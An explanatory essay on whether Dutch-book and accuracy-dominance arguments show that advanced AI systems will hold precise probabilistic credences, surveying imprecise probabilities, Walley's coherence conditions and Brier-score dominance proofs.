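# Do accuracy-dominance arguments imply that advanced AI systems will hold sharp probabilistic beliefs?

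## The claim, and what it means for a belief to be sharp

Bayesian epistemology measures how strongly an agent believes a proposition with a credence, a number from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). In the orthodox version of the theory, a rational agent has one exact credence in every proposition it can consider, and these credences obey the axioms of probability. Philosophers call such credences precise, or sharp. Others doubt, as George Boole did in 1854, that belief always comes in exact numbers. They model some beliefs with a set of numbers, none of which is privileged over the others.

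The disagreement bears on AI because some authors expect capable artificial agents to become orthodox Bayesians whatever design they start from. Their argument has three steps:

1. Rationality requires precise credences.
2. Capable systems come to meet the requirements of rationality.
3. So advanced AI systems will hold precise credences.

Step 1 is a philosophical claim whose defenders include Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*. Step 2 is a prediction about how machines develop, and it could be false even if step 1 is true.

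### Origins in writing on AI

An early version of the claim comes from the computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture. In Omohundro's sense, an agent is exploited if it loses resources without gaining anything it values. Suppose it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will pay to travel in a circle, and a rival who notices can profit. Omohundro argued from a theorem in economics that an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as if it maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. The probabilities come from "some subjective probability distribution", which the agent revises by Bayes' rule. Markets and natural selection act only against weaknesses that a competitor already exploits, but a self-improving AI could look for every possible weakness in its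 own design. Omohundro expected it to remove those that did not take too many resources to fix.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, developed the idea in two essays for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he asked how anyone could know that an advanced AI "would reason in probabilities". He answered that many separate theorems connect departures from probability and expected utility with self-defeating behaviour, which makes the two together the best default guess. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* describes how planning, reinforcement learning and selection for fitness all tend to remove a behaviour that does plainly worse than some readily available alternative, so what survives should look Bayesian to a human observer. Yudkowsky allowed that perfect coherence requires too much computation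 for any real agent and that some designs might avoid the pressure altogether. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, names Omohundro and Yudkowsky as the inspiration for the argument he examines.

Both men argued against inconsistency, but neither argued separately for exact numbers. The exact numbers come from the formalism, because the theorems they had in mind describe an agent with a single probability function. In these texts, neither man considered whether an agent with a set of probability functions could avoid the same losses, and much of the case for step 1 depends on the answer.

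### Precise and imprecise credences

Stating the alternative takes a little notation, which here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). Let Ω be the set of all the ways the world could be, and let a proposition X be the subset of Ω in which X is true. A probability function *p* gives every proposition a number, subject to two conditions:

- *p*(Ω) = 1, *p*(∅) = 0, and every other proposition gets a value from 0 to 1.
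- If X and Y cannot both be true, then *p*(X or Y) = *p*(X) + *p*(Y).

A single probability function, *p*, describes an orthodox Bayesian's whole belief state. When the agent learns E, it changes its credence in X to *p*(X and E) / *p*(E).

An agent with imprecise credences instead has a set *P* of probability functions, called a credal set (some authors call it a "representor"). The lower probability of X is the smallest value that any function in *P* assigns to X, and the upper probability is the largest (strictly, the infimum and supremum). The upper probability of X equals 1 minus the lower probability of not-X. When the agent gets new evidence, it updates every function in the set.

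Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, uses two coins to show the difference between sharp and imprecise credences. Your only relevant evidence about the first coin is that it is fair, and all parties agree on a credence of 0.5 in heads. Your only relevant evidence about the second, the mystery coin, is that the objective chance of heads lies between 0.05 and 0.95. An orthodox Bayesian will probably say 0.5 again. A defender of imprecise credences will say that your credal set should contain functions assigning heads every value from 0.05 to 0.95, which makes 0.05 your lower probability of heads and 0.95 your upper.

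The belief contains more information than its two bounds. If an urn holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in some unknown proportion, the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of yellow. Every function in the credal set also makes these two probabilities add up to 2/3, a constraint that the two intervals alone don't include.

An imprecise agent whose credence in heads is [0.05, 0.95] has no single true credence, so the interval is not a set of error bars around a best guess such as 0.5. A statistician's confidence interval is different because it estimates a quantity that has one true value. The mystery coin has such a value, its true chance of heads, but the agent's credence does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi made a related distinction in the 1970s. A person may have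 a sharp credence but be unable to introspect it, or a questioner may fail to elicit it. Levi thought this less interesting than a belief that remains indeterminate under perfect introspection. Anthony DiGiovanni adds in *Should you go with your best guess?* that the interval is also not a forecast of the number one would reach after thinking longer.

The difference affects choices. Suppose an agent prefers one bet to another only when every function in its credal set gives the first bet a higher expected value. Suppose it is offered either a ticket that pays $1 if the mystery coin lands heads or one that pays $1 if it lands tails. Some functions favour heads and some favour tails, so it prefers neither ticket. Now suppose the heads prize rises to $1.01. An agent with a hidden best guess of 0.5 would have been indifferent before, but would now prefer the heads ticket, which is worth 50.5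 cents to it, to the tails ticket, which is worth 50. The imprecise agent still prefers neither. At a probability of 0.05 for heads, the heads ticket is worth about five cents and the tails ticket 95, while the functions that favoured heads before still do.

The urn gives a second test, which Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". For someone who maximises expected utility, the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. No single probability function fits both preferences, so a hidden best guess can't explain them. A credal set can accommodate both, given a suitable decision rule, though some economists instead attribute them to a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet has rigged it.

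### Coherence, precision and calibration

Discussions of Bayesian AI often conflate three properties: coherence, precision and calibration. Credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms, and precise if each is one exact number. An agent is calibrated if its credences match how often the propositions turn out to be true. For example, about 30 percent of the propositions to which it gives credence 0.3 turn out to be true.

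An agent can have one of precision, coherence and calibration while lacking another. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives rain 0.9 and no rain 0.1 every morning is precise and coherent but very badly calibrated. Someone who gives heads 0.6 and tails 0.7, as in Yudkowsky's example, is precise but incoherent. The agent with the mystery coin is imprecise but coherent, in the sense that every function in its credal set obeys the axioms. So finding that an AI system had become more consistent or better calibrated would not by itself show that its beliefs had become sharp.

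### Three readings of the forecast

On the weakest reading of step 3, a system has sharp beliefs if it answers with a single number when asked how likely something is. Very little follows from meeting that condition, because an agent with an imprecise belief can name the midpoint of its range on request, and an agent whose credence is exactly 0.4 might report a range of 35 to 45 percent to signal that it feels unsure.

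On a more demanding reading, the system chooses as if it were maximising expected utility under one probability function, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to that function. Omohundro's "behave as if" is a claim of this kind. Yudkowsky explained the limits of such claims with the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and never meets one in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as they fit one of $590,000, and he may never have thought of a price at all. Similarly, a finite record of choices can fit many probability functions.

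Theorems that yield a unique probability function assume a good deal about the agent. DiGiovanni's essay gives the example of comparative beliefs, which are judgments that one thing is more likely than another. Suppose these judgments are complete, meaning that for any two propositions the agent judges one more likely or both equally likely. If the judgments also meet some further conditions, such as transitivity, exactly one probability function represents them. Without completeness, but with an added requirement of coherence, a set of functions represents them instead. The precise credence therefore depends on the theorist's assumption of completeness, though it can be mistaken for a discovery about the agent.

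On the strongest reading, the system's internal states encode a single probability function, which the system uses when it reasons and acts. Omohundro makes no such claim about probabilities in his lecture, although he did argue that an AI would want to have its utility function explicitly represented. Interpretivists would say that this reading adds nothing to the one about choices, because they hold that an agent's credences simply are whatever best explains and makes sense of its dispositions to act. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, points out that if rational agents must always act as though their credences were precise, then on the interpretivist view there is nothing left for imprecise credences to explain. Someone who rejects interpretivism can still say that a rational agent ought to have imprecise credences even if they never affect its behaviour.

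The two main families of argument for step 1 apply to different readings. Dutch-book arguments concern sets of bets that lose whatever happens, so they apply most directly to choices. Accuracy-dominance arguments compare belief states by how close they are to the truth in every possible world, so they apply to the belief state itself.

### Joyce and Carr on unclear evidence

There is also a direct argument against step 1, based on evidence rather than on bets or accuracy. James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, has made this argument at the greatest length, using examples like the mystery coin.

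The usual argument for 0.5 is that you have no reason to favour any chance between 0.05 and 0.95, so you should spread your credence evenly over them, and the average is 0.5. Joyce objects that your evidence does not support the even spread. He says that someone who settles on 0.5 is acting as if he had a reason to rule out the other possible chances, when none of his evidence bears on the matter. Joyce also considers a coin that could have any bias at all. Spreading your credence evenly over the biases makes every number of heads in a hundred tosses, from 0 to 100, equally likely. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, which is 1/606 greater than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. You would therefore have to consider a bet on fewer than 17 heads better than a bet on rolling a one, and it is doubtful that ignorance about the coin justifies that.

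Another problem with spreading your credence evenly is that the result depends on which quantity you spread it over. Bas van Fraassen illustrated this with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If you spread your credence evenly over side lengths, you give a side under half a metre a probability of 1/2, but if you spread it evenly over face areas, you give the same event a probability of 1/4. Joyce concludes that the evidence about the mystery coin singles out no number, and that you are being "epistemically irresponsible" unless your credal set covers the whole range.

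Carr thinks this confuses a credence with a belief about chance. A person can have credence 0.5 in heads and also believe that the chance of heads is probably something else. Their ignorance shows up in their other credences, for instance in how they respond to new evidence. Suppose both coins land heads three times in a row. If you are certain that the first coin is fair, your credence that it will land heads next stays at 0.5. If you began with an even spread over the mystery coin's possible chances, your credence for that coin rises to about 0.76. A precise agent can therefore tell the two cases apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this but notes that it does not justify preferring to bet on the fair coin, a preference that many people have and that seems reasonable to those who take ignorance seriously.

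Carr also argues that intervals are open to the same charge of arbitrariness as exact credences, using an example of Elga's. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. No exact number looks right as your credence that the next object will be toothpaste. But if your credence is instead the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, nothing seems to explain why it stops at 0.8 and not at 0.80001. One could make the endpoints matter less by giving some credence functions in the set more weight than others. Carr replies that these weights are just the agent's credences about which credences the evidence supports, and an orthodox Bayesian can already have those. *Should you go with your best guess?* responds that an interval with arbitrary ends is still less arbitrary than a single point, and that the agent may have no more reason to settle on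 exact weights than it had to settle on an exact credence. That seems a fair answer to the charge that intervals are no improvement, though it leaves the exact endpoints unexplained.

According to Carr, even if Joyce is right that the evidence picks out no exact degree of support, it doesn't follow that credences should be imprecise. Suppose she promises to pay you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers to your lecture, and you arrive in trousers on the borderline of neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether she owes you the money, but it would be absurd to conclude that she must pay in some indeterminate way. In her words, "Indeterminacy in obligations doesn't entail an obligation to indeterminacy". Similarly, unclear evidence may leave it indeterminate which precise credence you ought to have, but any credence you do have is precise.

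The reply seriously weakens the view that unclear evidence requires imprecise credences, but it gives much less support to step 1. Carr sets out to show that precise credences are always permissible, whereas the forecast about AI depends on their being required. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson argue that an interpretivist should at least permit imprecise credences, because a finite agent's dispositions will not fix a unique pair of probability and utility functions, and Carr herself finds this argument compelling. If both kinds are permissible, a system could meet every requirement of rationality and still have no exact credence in many propositions.

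## Dutch books, and why they allow a range of prices

The older of the two main arguments for step 1 is about betting. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched it in 1926, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept at its own prices but that together lose it money whatever happens. Ramsey and de Finetti held that an agent is safe from Dutch books only if its credences obey the probability axioms. The argument therefore supports coherence, but whether it also supports exact credences depends on a rule about how the agent has to trade.

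### The argument

Take a ticket that pays $1 if a proposition is true and nothing if it is false. In the version that Hájek sets out in *Dutch Book Arguments*, the argument has four premises:

1. An agent's credence in a proposition is its price for the ticket. If its credence in Heads is 0.6, it will buy or sell the Heads ticket at 60 cents.
2. If its prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses money in every possible outcome.
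3. If such a set exists, a bookmaker could inflict a loss on the agent, come what may.
4. An agent open to such a loss is irrational.

It follows that incoherent credences are irrational. The second premise is a mathematical result, the Dutch-book theorem, and the other three are philosophical claims.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in Heads and 0.6 in Tails. It pays 60 cents for each ticket, $1.20 in all. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whichever way the coin lands. If its credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1, so the agent would again lose 20 cents. The bookmaker needs no special knowledge of the coin in either case.

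The proof gives a losing set of bets for each axiom an agent might break. If the agent prices a ticket on something certain to be true below $1, it will sell the ticket for less than the $1 it must pay out, and if it prices the ticket above $1, it will buy it for more than the $1 it gets back. If it puts a negative price on any ticket, it will pay someone to take a ticket that can't lose them money. For the addition rule, suppose X and Y can't both be true. Let *x* and *y* be the agent's prices for tickets on each, and let *z* be its price for a ticket on "X or Y". The two separate tickets together pay the same as the combined ticket. If *z* is greater than *x* + *y*, the bookmaker sells the agent the combined ticket and buys the separate ones from it. The payouts cancel, and the agent loses *z* − (*x* + *y*). If *z* is less than *x* + *y*, the bookmaker makes the opposite trades.

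On its own, this theorem gives nobody a reason to be coherent, because coherent agents might be just as vulnerable. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book. When the number of bets is finite, this follows from their expected value. By the agent's own probability function, each bet at the agent's price has an expected value of zero, so any collection of them does too. A Dutch book would have a negative expected value, because it loses money in every outcome.

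### What the loss shows

Taken literally, the last two premises are easy to attack. Most agents never meet a bookmaker of this kind, and an agent who sees the bets coming can turn them down. Hájek remarks that going to Venice exposes you to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which is hardly a reason to stay away. The third premise also assumes that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts. That is false for someone who needs the bus fare home, if neither of two prizes covers the fare but both together would. Theorists can avoid this problem by measuring prizes in units that each have the same value to the agent. But losing money is still different from believing badly. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures anyone who violates probability theory. Such a force would make incoherence unwise, but for reasons unrelated to the quality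 of anyone's beliefs.

Ramsey had a better interpretation, which Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt later defended. On this view, the loss only illustrates a fault that was already there. Ramsey wrote that an incoherent agent's choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 will pay $1.20 for a Heads ticket and a Tails ticket, which together amount to a dollar. If it values an ordinary dollar at $1, it has put two values on the same thing, which is a kind of inconsistency whether or not anyone exploits it. Some philosophers still doubt that the fault lies in the agent's beliefs and not just in its preferences, but the diagnosis is reasonable at least for the addition rule.

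### Where the single price comes from

So far every agent has had one price per ticket, because the first premise requires it. De Finetti built this requirement into his definition of an agent's value for a gamble, which is the unique price at which the agent would buy or sell the gamble in any quantity. The *Formal appendix* to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on imprecise probabilities states the assumption as a rule that if you are unwilling to buy a bet at some price, you must be happy to sell it at that price.

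An agent that meets this condition already has an exact number for every proposition before the argument turns to sure losses. The theorem then shows how those numbers must fit together, but not why the agent must have a single number for each proposition. Ramsey's wording is consistent with this, since he said that any "definite set of degrees of belief" that broke the laws of probability would be inconsistent.

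The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which can be quantified, from uncertainty, which cannot. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains that this distinction disappears if we assume that the odds at which a person would bet for or against an event always reveal her probability for it.

Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, isolates the assumption by working from four conditions on preferences among bets, which he takes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Three of them are mild:

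- If one set of bets pays at least as much as another in every outcome, the agent finds it at least as good.
- Preferences are transitive.
- If each bet in one set is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the first set is at least as good as the second.

The fourth, Complementarity, is a restricted form of completeness. For any bet, the agent must find one side at least as good as the other. Bradley accepts the first three and rejects Complementarity.

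His example is a version of Ellsberg's urn with 30 red marbles and 70 that are yellow or blue. Each winning ticket pays $1. A very cautious bettor will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket on red, but nothing for either a ticket on yellow or a ticket on blue. Under complementarity, refusing to buy yellow at 10 cents counts as being willing to sell it at 10 cents, which amounts to paying 90 cents for a ticket on "not yellow". By the same reasoning, she must pay 90 cents for "not blue". She will also pay 60 cents for "not red", which she thinks is worth 70. The three tickets cost $2.40, and exactly two of them win, so she loses 40 cents whichever colour is drawn. But she never agreed to the trades on yellow and blue. She declined to buy those tickets because she knew too little about the two colours, which doesn't give her a reason to bet heavily against them.

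### An agent with two prices

The statistician Cedric Smith dropped the single-price rule in 1961, and Peter Walley built a full theory on the same idea in 1991. Their agent names a highest buying price and a lowest selling price, and may decline to trade in between. If its range for Heads is 0.3 to 0.7, it buys the Heads ticket at 30 cents or less and sells it at 70 cents or more.

Its range for Tails is the same. Buying a Tails ticket at 30 cents wins 70 cents if the coin lands tails and loses 30 cents if it lands heads, and selling a Heads ticket at 70 cents has exactly the same results. A bookmaker therefore has only two kinds of trade to work with. Suppose he sells the agent *n* Heads tickets at 30 cents and buys *m* Heads tickets from it at 70 cents, which are the worst prices the agent will accept. In dollars, the agent's result is:

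- 0.70*n* − 0.30*m* if the coin lands heads
- 0.70*m* − 0.30*n* if it lands tails

A Dutch book would need both amounts to be negative. But they add up to 0.40(*n* + *m*), which is positive if any ticket is traded, so at least one of them must be positive. If the bookmaker makes one trade of each kind, the agent gains 40 cents for certain.

Kemeny and Lehman's converse holds for much the same reason. At any probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.7, such as 0.5, every trade the agent accepts has an expected value of zero or more, so no collection of them can lose in every outcome. The probability only has to lie within the agent's range, so the agent does not have to regard it as its credence.

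An agent with a range of prices still faces a different objection, that it passes up sure gains. Suppose someone offers Bradley's cautious bettor tickets on yellow and blue at 10 cents each and on red at 30 cents. Together the three cost 50 cents and are sure to pay $1, yet she would refuse the yellow and blue tickets if she considered each alone. Bradley answers that she can evaluate the package as a whole, and that it makes the same 50-cent profit under every function in her credal set. This answer works when she can see all the bets at once, but bets that arrive one after another are a harder problem.

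### Walley's two conditions

The coin example is a special case of a general result. Suppose an agent has a buying price L(X) and a selling price U(X) for each of a number of propositions. The agent avoids sure loss if and only if some probability function *p* satisfies L(X) ≤ *p*(X) ≤ U(X) for every such X. The agent who would pay 60 cents for either side of a coin is open to a sure loss because no probability function gives both sides 0.6 or more.

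Exact, coherent prices avoid sure loss, but so do many others. The buying prices of 0.3 for Heads and 0.3 for Tails add up to only 0.6, so they violate the probability axioms, but they still avoid sure loss. As Hájek says, for agents with ranges of prices, obeying the axioms is sufficient for avoiding sure loss but not necessary.

The test is also very easy to pass. An agent whose range is 0 to 1 for everything will never pay anything for a ticket or sell one for less than $1, so nobody can profit from it. It could keep that range even for a coin it knows to be fair. Avoiding Dutch books is therefore not enough to make beliefs reasonable, whether they are exact or not.

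Walley therefore added a stronger condition called coherence, which applies to buying and selling prices and differs from obeying the probability axioms. An agent's prices are coherent if no combination of trades it already accepts commits it to a better price than the one it has named. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, illustrates this with Jack, a game-show contestant drawing a ball from an urn. The first prize pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. The second pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. Jack will pay up to €5,000 for the first prize and €4,000 for the second, and will sell the second only for €6,000 or more.

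These prices avoid sure loss, since they fit someone who is certain that the ball is red. But compare a trade Jack accepts with one he refuses:

| Trade | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first prize for €5,000 (accepts) | +€5,000 | €0 | −€5,000 |
| Sell the second prize for €5,000 (refuses) | +€5,000 | €0 | −€4,000 |

The trade he refuses would leave him better off if the ball is black and no worse off otherwise. His other prices already commit him to selling the second prize for €5,000, so his asking price of €6,000 is a mistake, although no bookmaker could use it to guarantee a profit.

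If Jack corrects the mistake, his prices are those of an agent with a credal set. Buying prices are coherent in Walley's sense if and only if there is a set of probability functions such that each price is the lowest expected value that any function in the set gives to the gamble. For a ticket on a single proposition, that price is the proposition's lower probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result an exact analogue of de Finetti's theorem with less demanding premises. If an agent's buying and selling prices are equal for every gamble, the set contains only one function, as in de Finetti's theorem. So without the single-price rule, the betting argument supports having a credal set, and an exact credence is only one way to satisfy it.

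The analogy has one gap, because a complete list of exact prices fixes a unique probability function, while several credal sets can produce the same buying and selling prices. A set containing only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 for Heads gives the same prices as a set containing every probability from 0.3 to 0.7. The difference could matter to someone who knows that a coin is strongly biased but doesn't know which way. As Bradley points out, she can rule out a chance of 0.5, but her prices will be the same as if she couldn't.

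### When the agent cannot decline

The natural defence of the single-price rule is that an agent can't always refuse to bet. Someone who owns a Heads ticket and is offered a price for it must either keep it or sell it. A strict behaviourist would add that, whichever she does, we can take her to find it at least as good as the alternative, so having no preference looks exactly like being indifferent. But a small bonus can distinguish the two, as the mystery coin example showed, because it settles the matter for an indifferent agent and may not for one with no preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce also objects that choices reveal what a person wants only in some situations, and that identifying those situations requires further facts about the person's state of mind.

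Jon Williamson defends requiring a single price on more practical grounds. People may refuse all but extremely favourable bets for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, in which case we learn little from the gap between their buying and selling prices. Making them name one price at least gives us some information. But Mark Kaplan had already pointed out in 1983 that naming 0.8 because you were told to name something doesn't mean you had a reason to choose 0.8.

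Bradley makes a similar point with a more extreme rule. Suppose an agent had to take one side of every bet and the only prices allowed were $0 and $1. To avoid a Dutch book, it would have to treat every proposition as true or false, in a logically consistent way. The rule would force it to do this even if it were uncertain. Similarly, an agent that is required to give exact prices may give them without having sharp beliefs.

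Kaplan and Bradley are right about beliefs, but the defence of a single price keeps some force for behaviour.

Bradley grants that an agent forced to take one side of every bet must price bets according to a probability function or be open to a Dutch book. An agent with a range of credences can avoid the Dutch book by picking one function from its credal set, such as one that gives Heads 0.5, and using it for every bet it faces. It then chooses as if it had a sharp credence, which lends some support to the as-if reading of the forecast in settings where the agent can't refuse bets. But a function in the set that gives Heads 0.6 would have been just as safe, and the agent could return to its range once it was free to decline.

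### Betting against someone who knows the answer

Prices can also misrepresent the beliefs of an agent with exact credences. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that must post a single price for a ticket, after which its opponent decides whether to buy or sell. Suppose the agent believes that the opponent already knows whether the ticket will win. Then any price strictly between $0 and $1 guarantees the agent a loss, because the opponent will always take the winning side. The opponent makes different trades depending on what he knows, and no single set of trades loses in every outcome, so this is not a Dutch book.

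The agent's best response is to exaggerate. If its credence is 0.6 and it posts 60 cents, it expects to lose 48 cents, from a 60 percent chance of losing 40 cents and a 40 percent chance of losing 60. If it posts $1, it loses nothing when the ticket wins and $1 when it doesn't, for an expected loss of 40 cents. The best price is $1 for any credence above 0.5 and $0 for any credence below it, so the posted price shows only whether the credence is above or below 0.5.

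Letting the agent post separate buying and selling prices protects it better but reveals even less about its beliefs. Whatever it believes, it has reason to offer to buy at $0 and sell at $1, because this guarantees that it neither gains nor loses. An observer who sees a range of 0 to 1 can't tell whether the agent is completely ignorant or sensibly afraid of its opponent. This supports part of Williamson's complaint. Although requiring a single price for both buying and selling builds in precision, separate prices don't reliably measure imprecision either.

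De Finetti recognised that his pricing game rewards strategic play, and he proposed a second game with no opponent. In this game, an agent announces forecasts and receives a penalty, the Brier score, that grows with the forecasts' distance from the truth. He proved that a set of exact prices is safe from a Dutch book if and only if no rival set of forecasts is sure to receive a lower total penalty than the same numbers announced as forecasts.

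## Accuracy dominance for precise credences

The second main argument for step 1 is based on how far credences are from the truth, and it grew out of de Finetti's penalty game. James Joyce, who also defends imprecise credences, gave the argument its philosophical form. In 1998 he argued that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate, regardless of any betting losses, because some coherent credences would be closer to the truth however the world turned out.

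### The Brier score and strict propriety

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let *v*(X) be the truth value of X in a given world. An agent with credences *c* receives this penalty in that world:

B(*c*) = Σ (*v*(X) − *c*(X))²

The sum covers every proposition in which the agent has a credence. A perfect score is 0. The philosopher John Norton writes in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the rule in 1950 because weather forecasters were shading their forecasts to improve their ratings.

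The Brier score removes the incentive to do that. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is *p* and she announces *x*. Her expected penalty is:

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if *x* = *p*, so she expects the lowest penalty if she reports her real credence. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.6, who expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65.

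Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Let *s*(1, *x*) be the penalty for credence *x* in a true proposition and *s*(0, *x*) the penalty for credence *x* in a false one. The rule is strictly proper if, for every *p* from 0 to 1, the expected penalty *p* *s*(1, *x*) + (1 − *p*) *s*(0, *x*) is lowest only at *x* = *p*.

Some sensible-looking rules don't qualify. If the penalty is the absolute difference between credence and truth value, rather than its square, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.48 if she reports 0.6, 0.47 if she reports 0.65, and only 0.40 if she reports 1. She therefore has an incentive to exaggerate, the same one an agent has when posting a single price to an opponent who already knows the answer.

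### Why some coherent credences always do better

The earlier agent with credence 0.6 in Heads and 0.6 in Tails, who would lose 20 cents to a bookmaker, has a Brier score of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52 if the coin lands heads, and the same score if it lands tails. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The second agent is more accurate in every possible world, so its credences accuracy-dominate those of the first.

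A diagram shows why, with the credence in Heads plotted along one side of a square and the credence in Tails along the other. The coin's two possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the Brier score is the squared distance from the agent's point to the corner that is actual. Coherent credences add up to 1, so they lie on the line between those corners. The point (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02. The segment joining these two points meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem, moving from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) reduces the squared distance to each corner by 0.02, from 0.52 to 0.50.

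The same reasoning works for any finite number of propositions. Each possible world gives a list of truth values, such as (1, 0, 1), which is a point in a space with one dimension per proposition. De Finetti showed that credences are coherent if and only if they are a weighted average of these points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The weights are the probabilities of the worlds. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the points, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them.

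Now take an incoherent point *f* outside the hull, and let *g* be the point of the hull nearest to it. Draw a triangle from *f* to *g* to any world's point *v*. The angle at *g* must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from *g* towards *v* would stay inside the hull and end up nearer to *f*, which is impossible because *g* is already the nearest point. It follows that:

(distance from *f* to *v*)² ≥ (distance from *g* to *v*)² + (distance from *f* to *g*)²

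So *g* is closer than *f* to every world's point at once.

Suppose that someone has credence 0.95 that George Eliot wrote more than six novels but only 0.55 that she wrote more than five. These credences are incoherent, because the first claim entails the second. The nearest coherent credences are 0.75 in each claim.

| Novels Eliot wrote | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Penalty for 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
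| More than six | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Exactly six | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| Five or fewer | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The squared distance between the two sets of credences is 0.08. The penalty falls by the same amount in the first and third cases, where the angle is 90 degrees, and by 0.48 in the second, where the angle is wider. The distance to the hull also measures how incoherent someone's credences are. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) develops measures of this kind and gives conditions under which exactly one set of coherent credences is nearest.

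Coherent credences have no such rival. If other credences scored better than a probability function *p* in every world, they would also have a better expected score, calculated with *p*. But under a strictly proper rule, *p* has the best expected score by that calculation.

### The theorem and the norm

Squared distance is specific to the Brier score, but the proof works for other rules too. Predd and colleagues showed that every continuous strictly proper rule corresponds to a strictly convex curve φ. The penalty for credence *x* when the truth value is *y*, beyond what a perfect credence would have received, is the height of the curve at *y* above the tangent drawn at *x*:

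φ(*y*) − φ(*x*) − φ′(*x*)(*y* − *x*)

Mathematicians call this height a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, φ(*x*) = *x*² − *x* and the height is (*y* − *x*)². For other curves, the height can change when *x* and *y* are swapped, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, but it still satisfies the inequality that the proof requires.

De Finetti proved the result for the Brier score, and Leonard Savage described the wider class of proper rules in 1971. Predd and colleagues covered continuous strictly proper rules that score each proposition separately and add up the results. Richard Pettigrew later announced that the adding-up condition was unnecessary. His proof had a flaw, but Michael Nielsen found a correct one, as did Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states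 the theorem in two parts, which hold for any continuous and strictly proper measure over a finite set of propositions:

1. For every incoherent credence function, some coherent one is more accurate in every possible world.
2. For a coherent credence function, no alternative is at least as accurate in every world and more accurate in some.

To get from scores to a conclusion about rationality, the argument adds the norm that it is irrational to choose an option if some alternative is better in every world and nothing dominates that alternative, even weakly. The second condition is needed because, if you could have any sum of money you named, every choice would be worse than some other, and you would hardly be irrational for naming one. Part 2 of the theorem guarantees that coherent credences meet this condition. Probabilism follows, provided that a continuous, strictly proper rule is the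 right way to measure inaccuracy.

### Only exact credences enter the comparison

In the theorem, a belief state is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each proposition. Both the incoherent state and the states that might dominate it take this form. Like the Dutch-book theorem, the result therefore shows how exact credences should relate to one another, but not that an agent should have them. An agent whose credence in Heads is a range from 0.3 to 0.7 isn't represented by a single point in the square. The Brier score isn't defined for that range, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a sharp state would dominate it. Each function in the agent's credal set is coherent and therefore not dominated, but this doesn't determine how accurate the set is as a whole.

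Joyce can therefore defend both accuracy dominance and imprecise credences without contradicting himself. The whole approach assumes from the start that an agent can always compare its confidence in two propositions and that a real number captures the comparison. Norton says each assumption needs its own justification.

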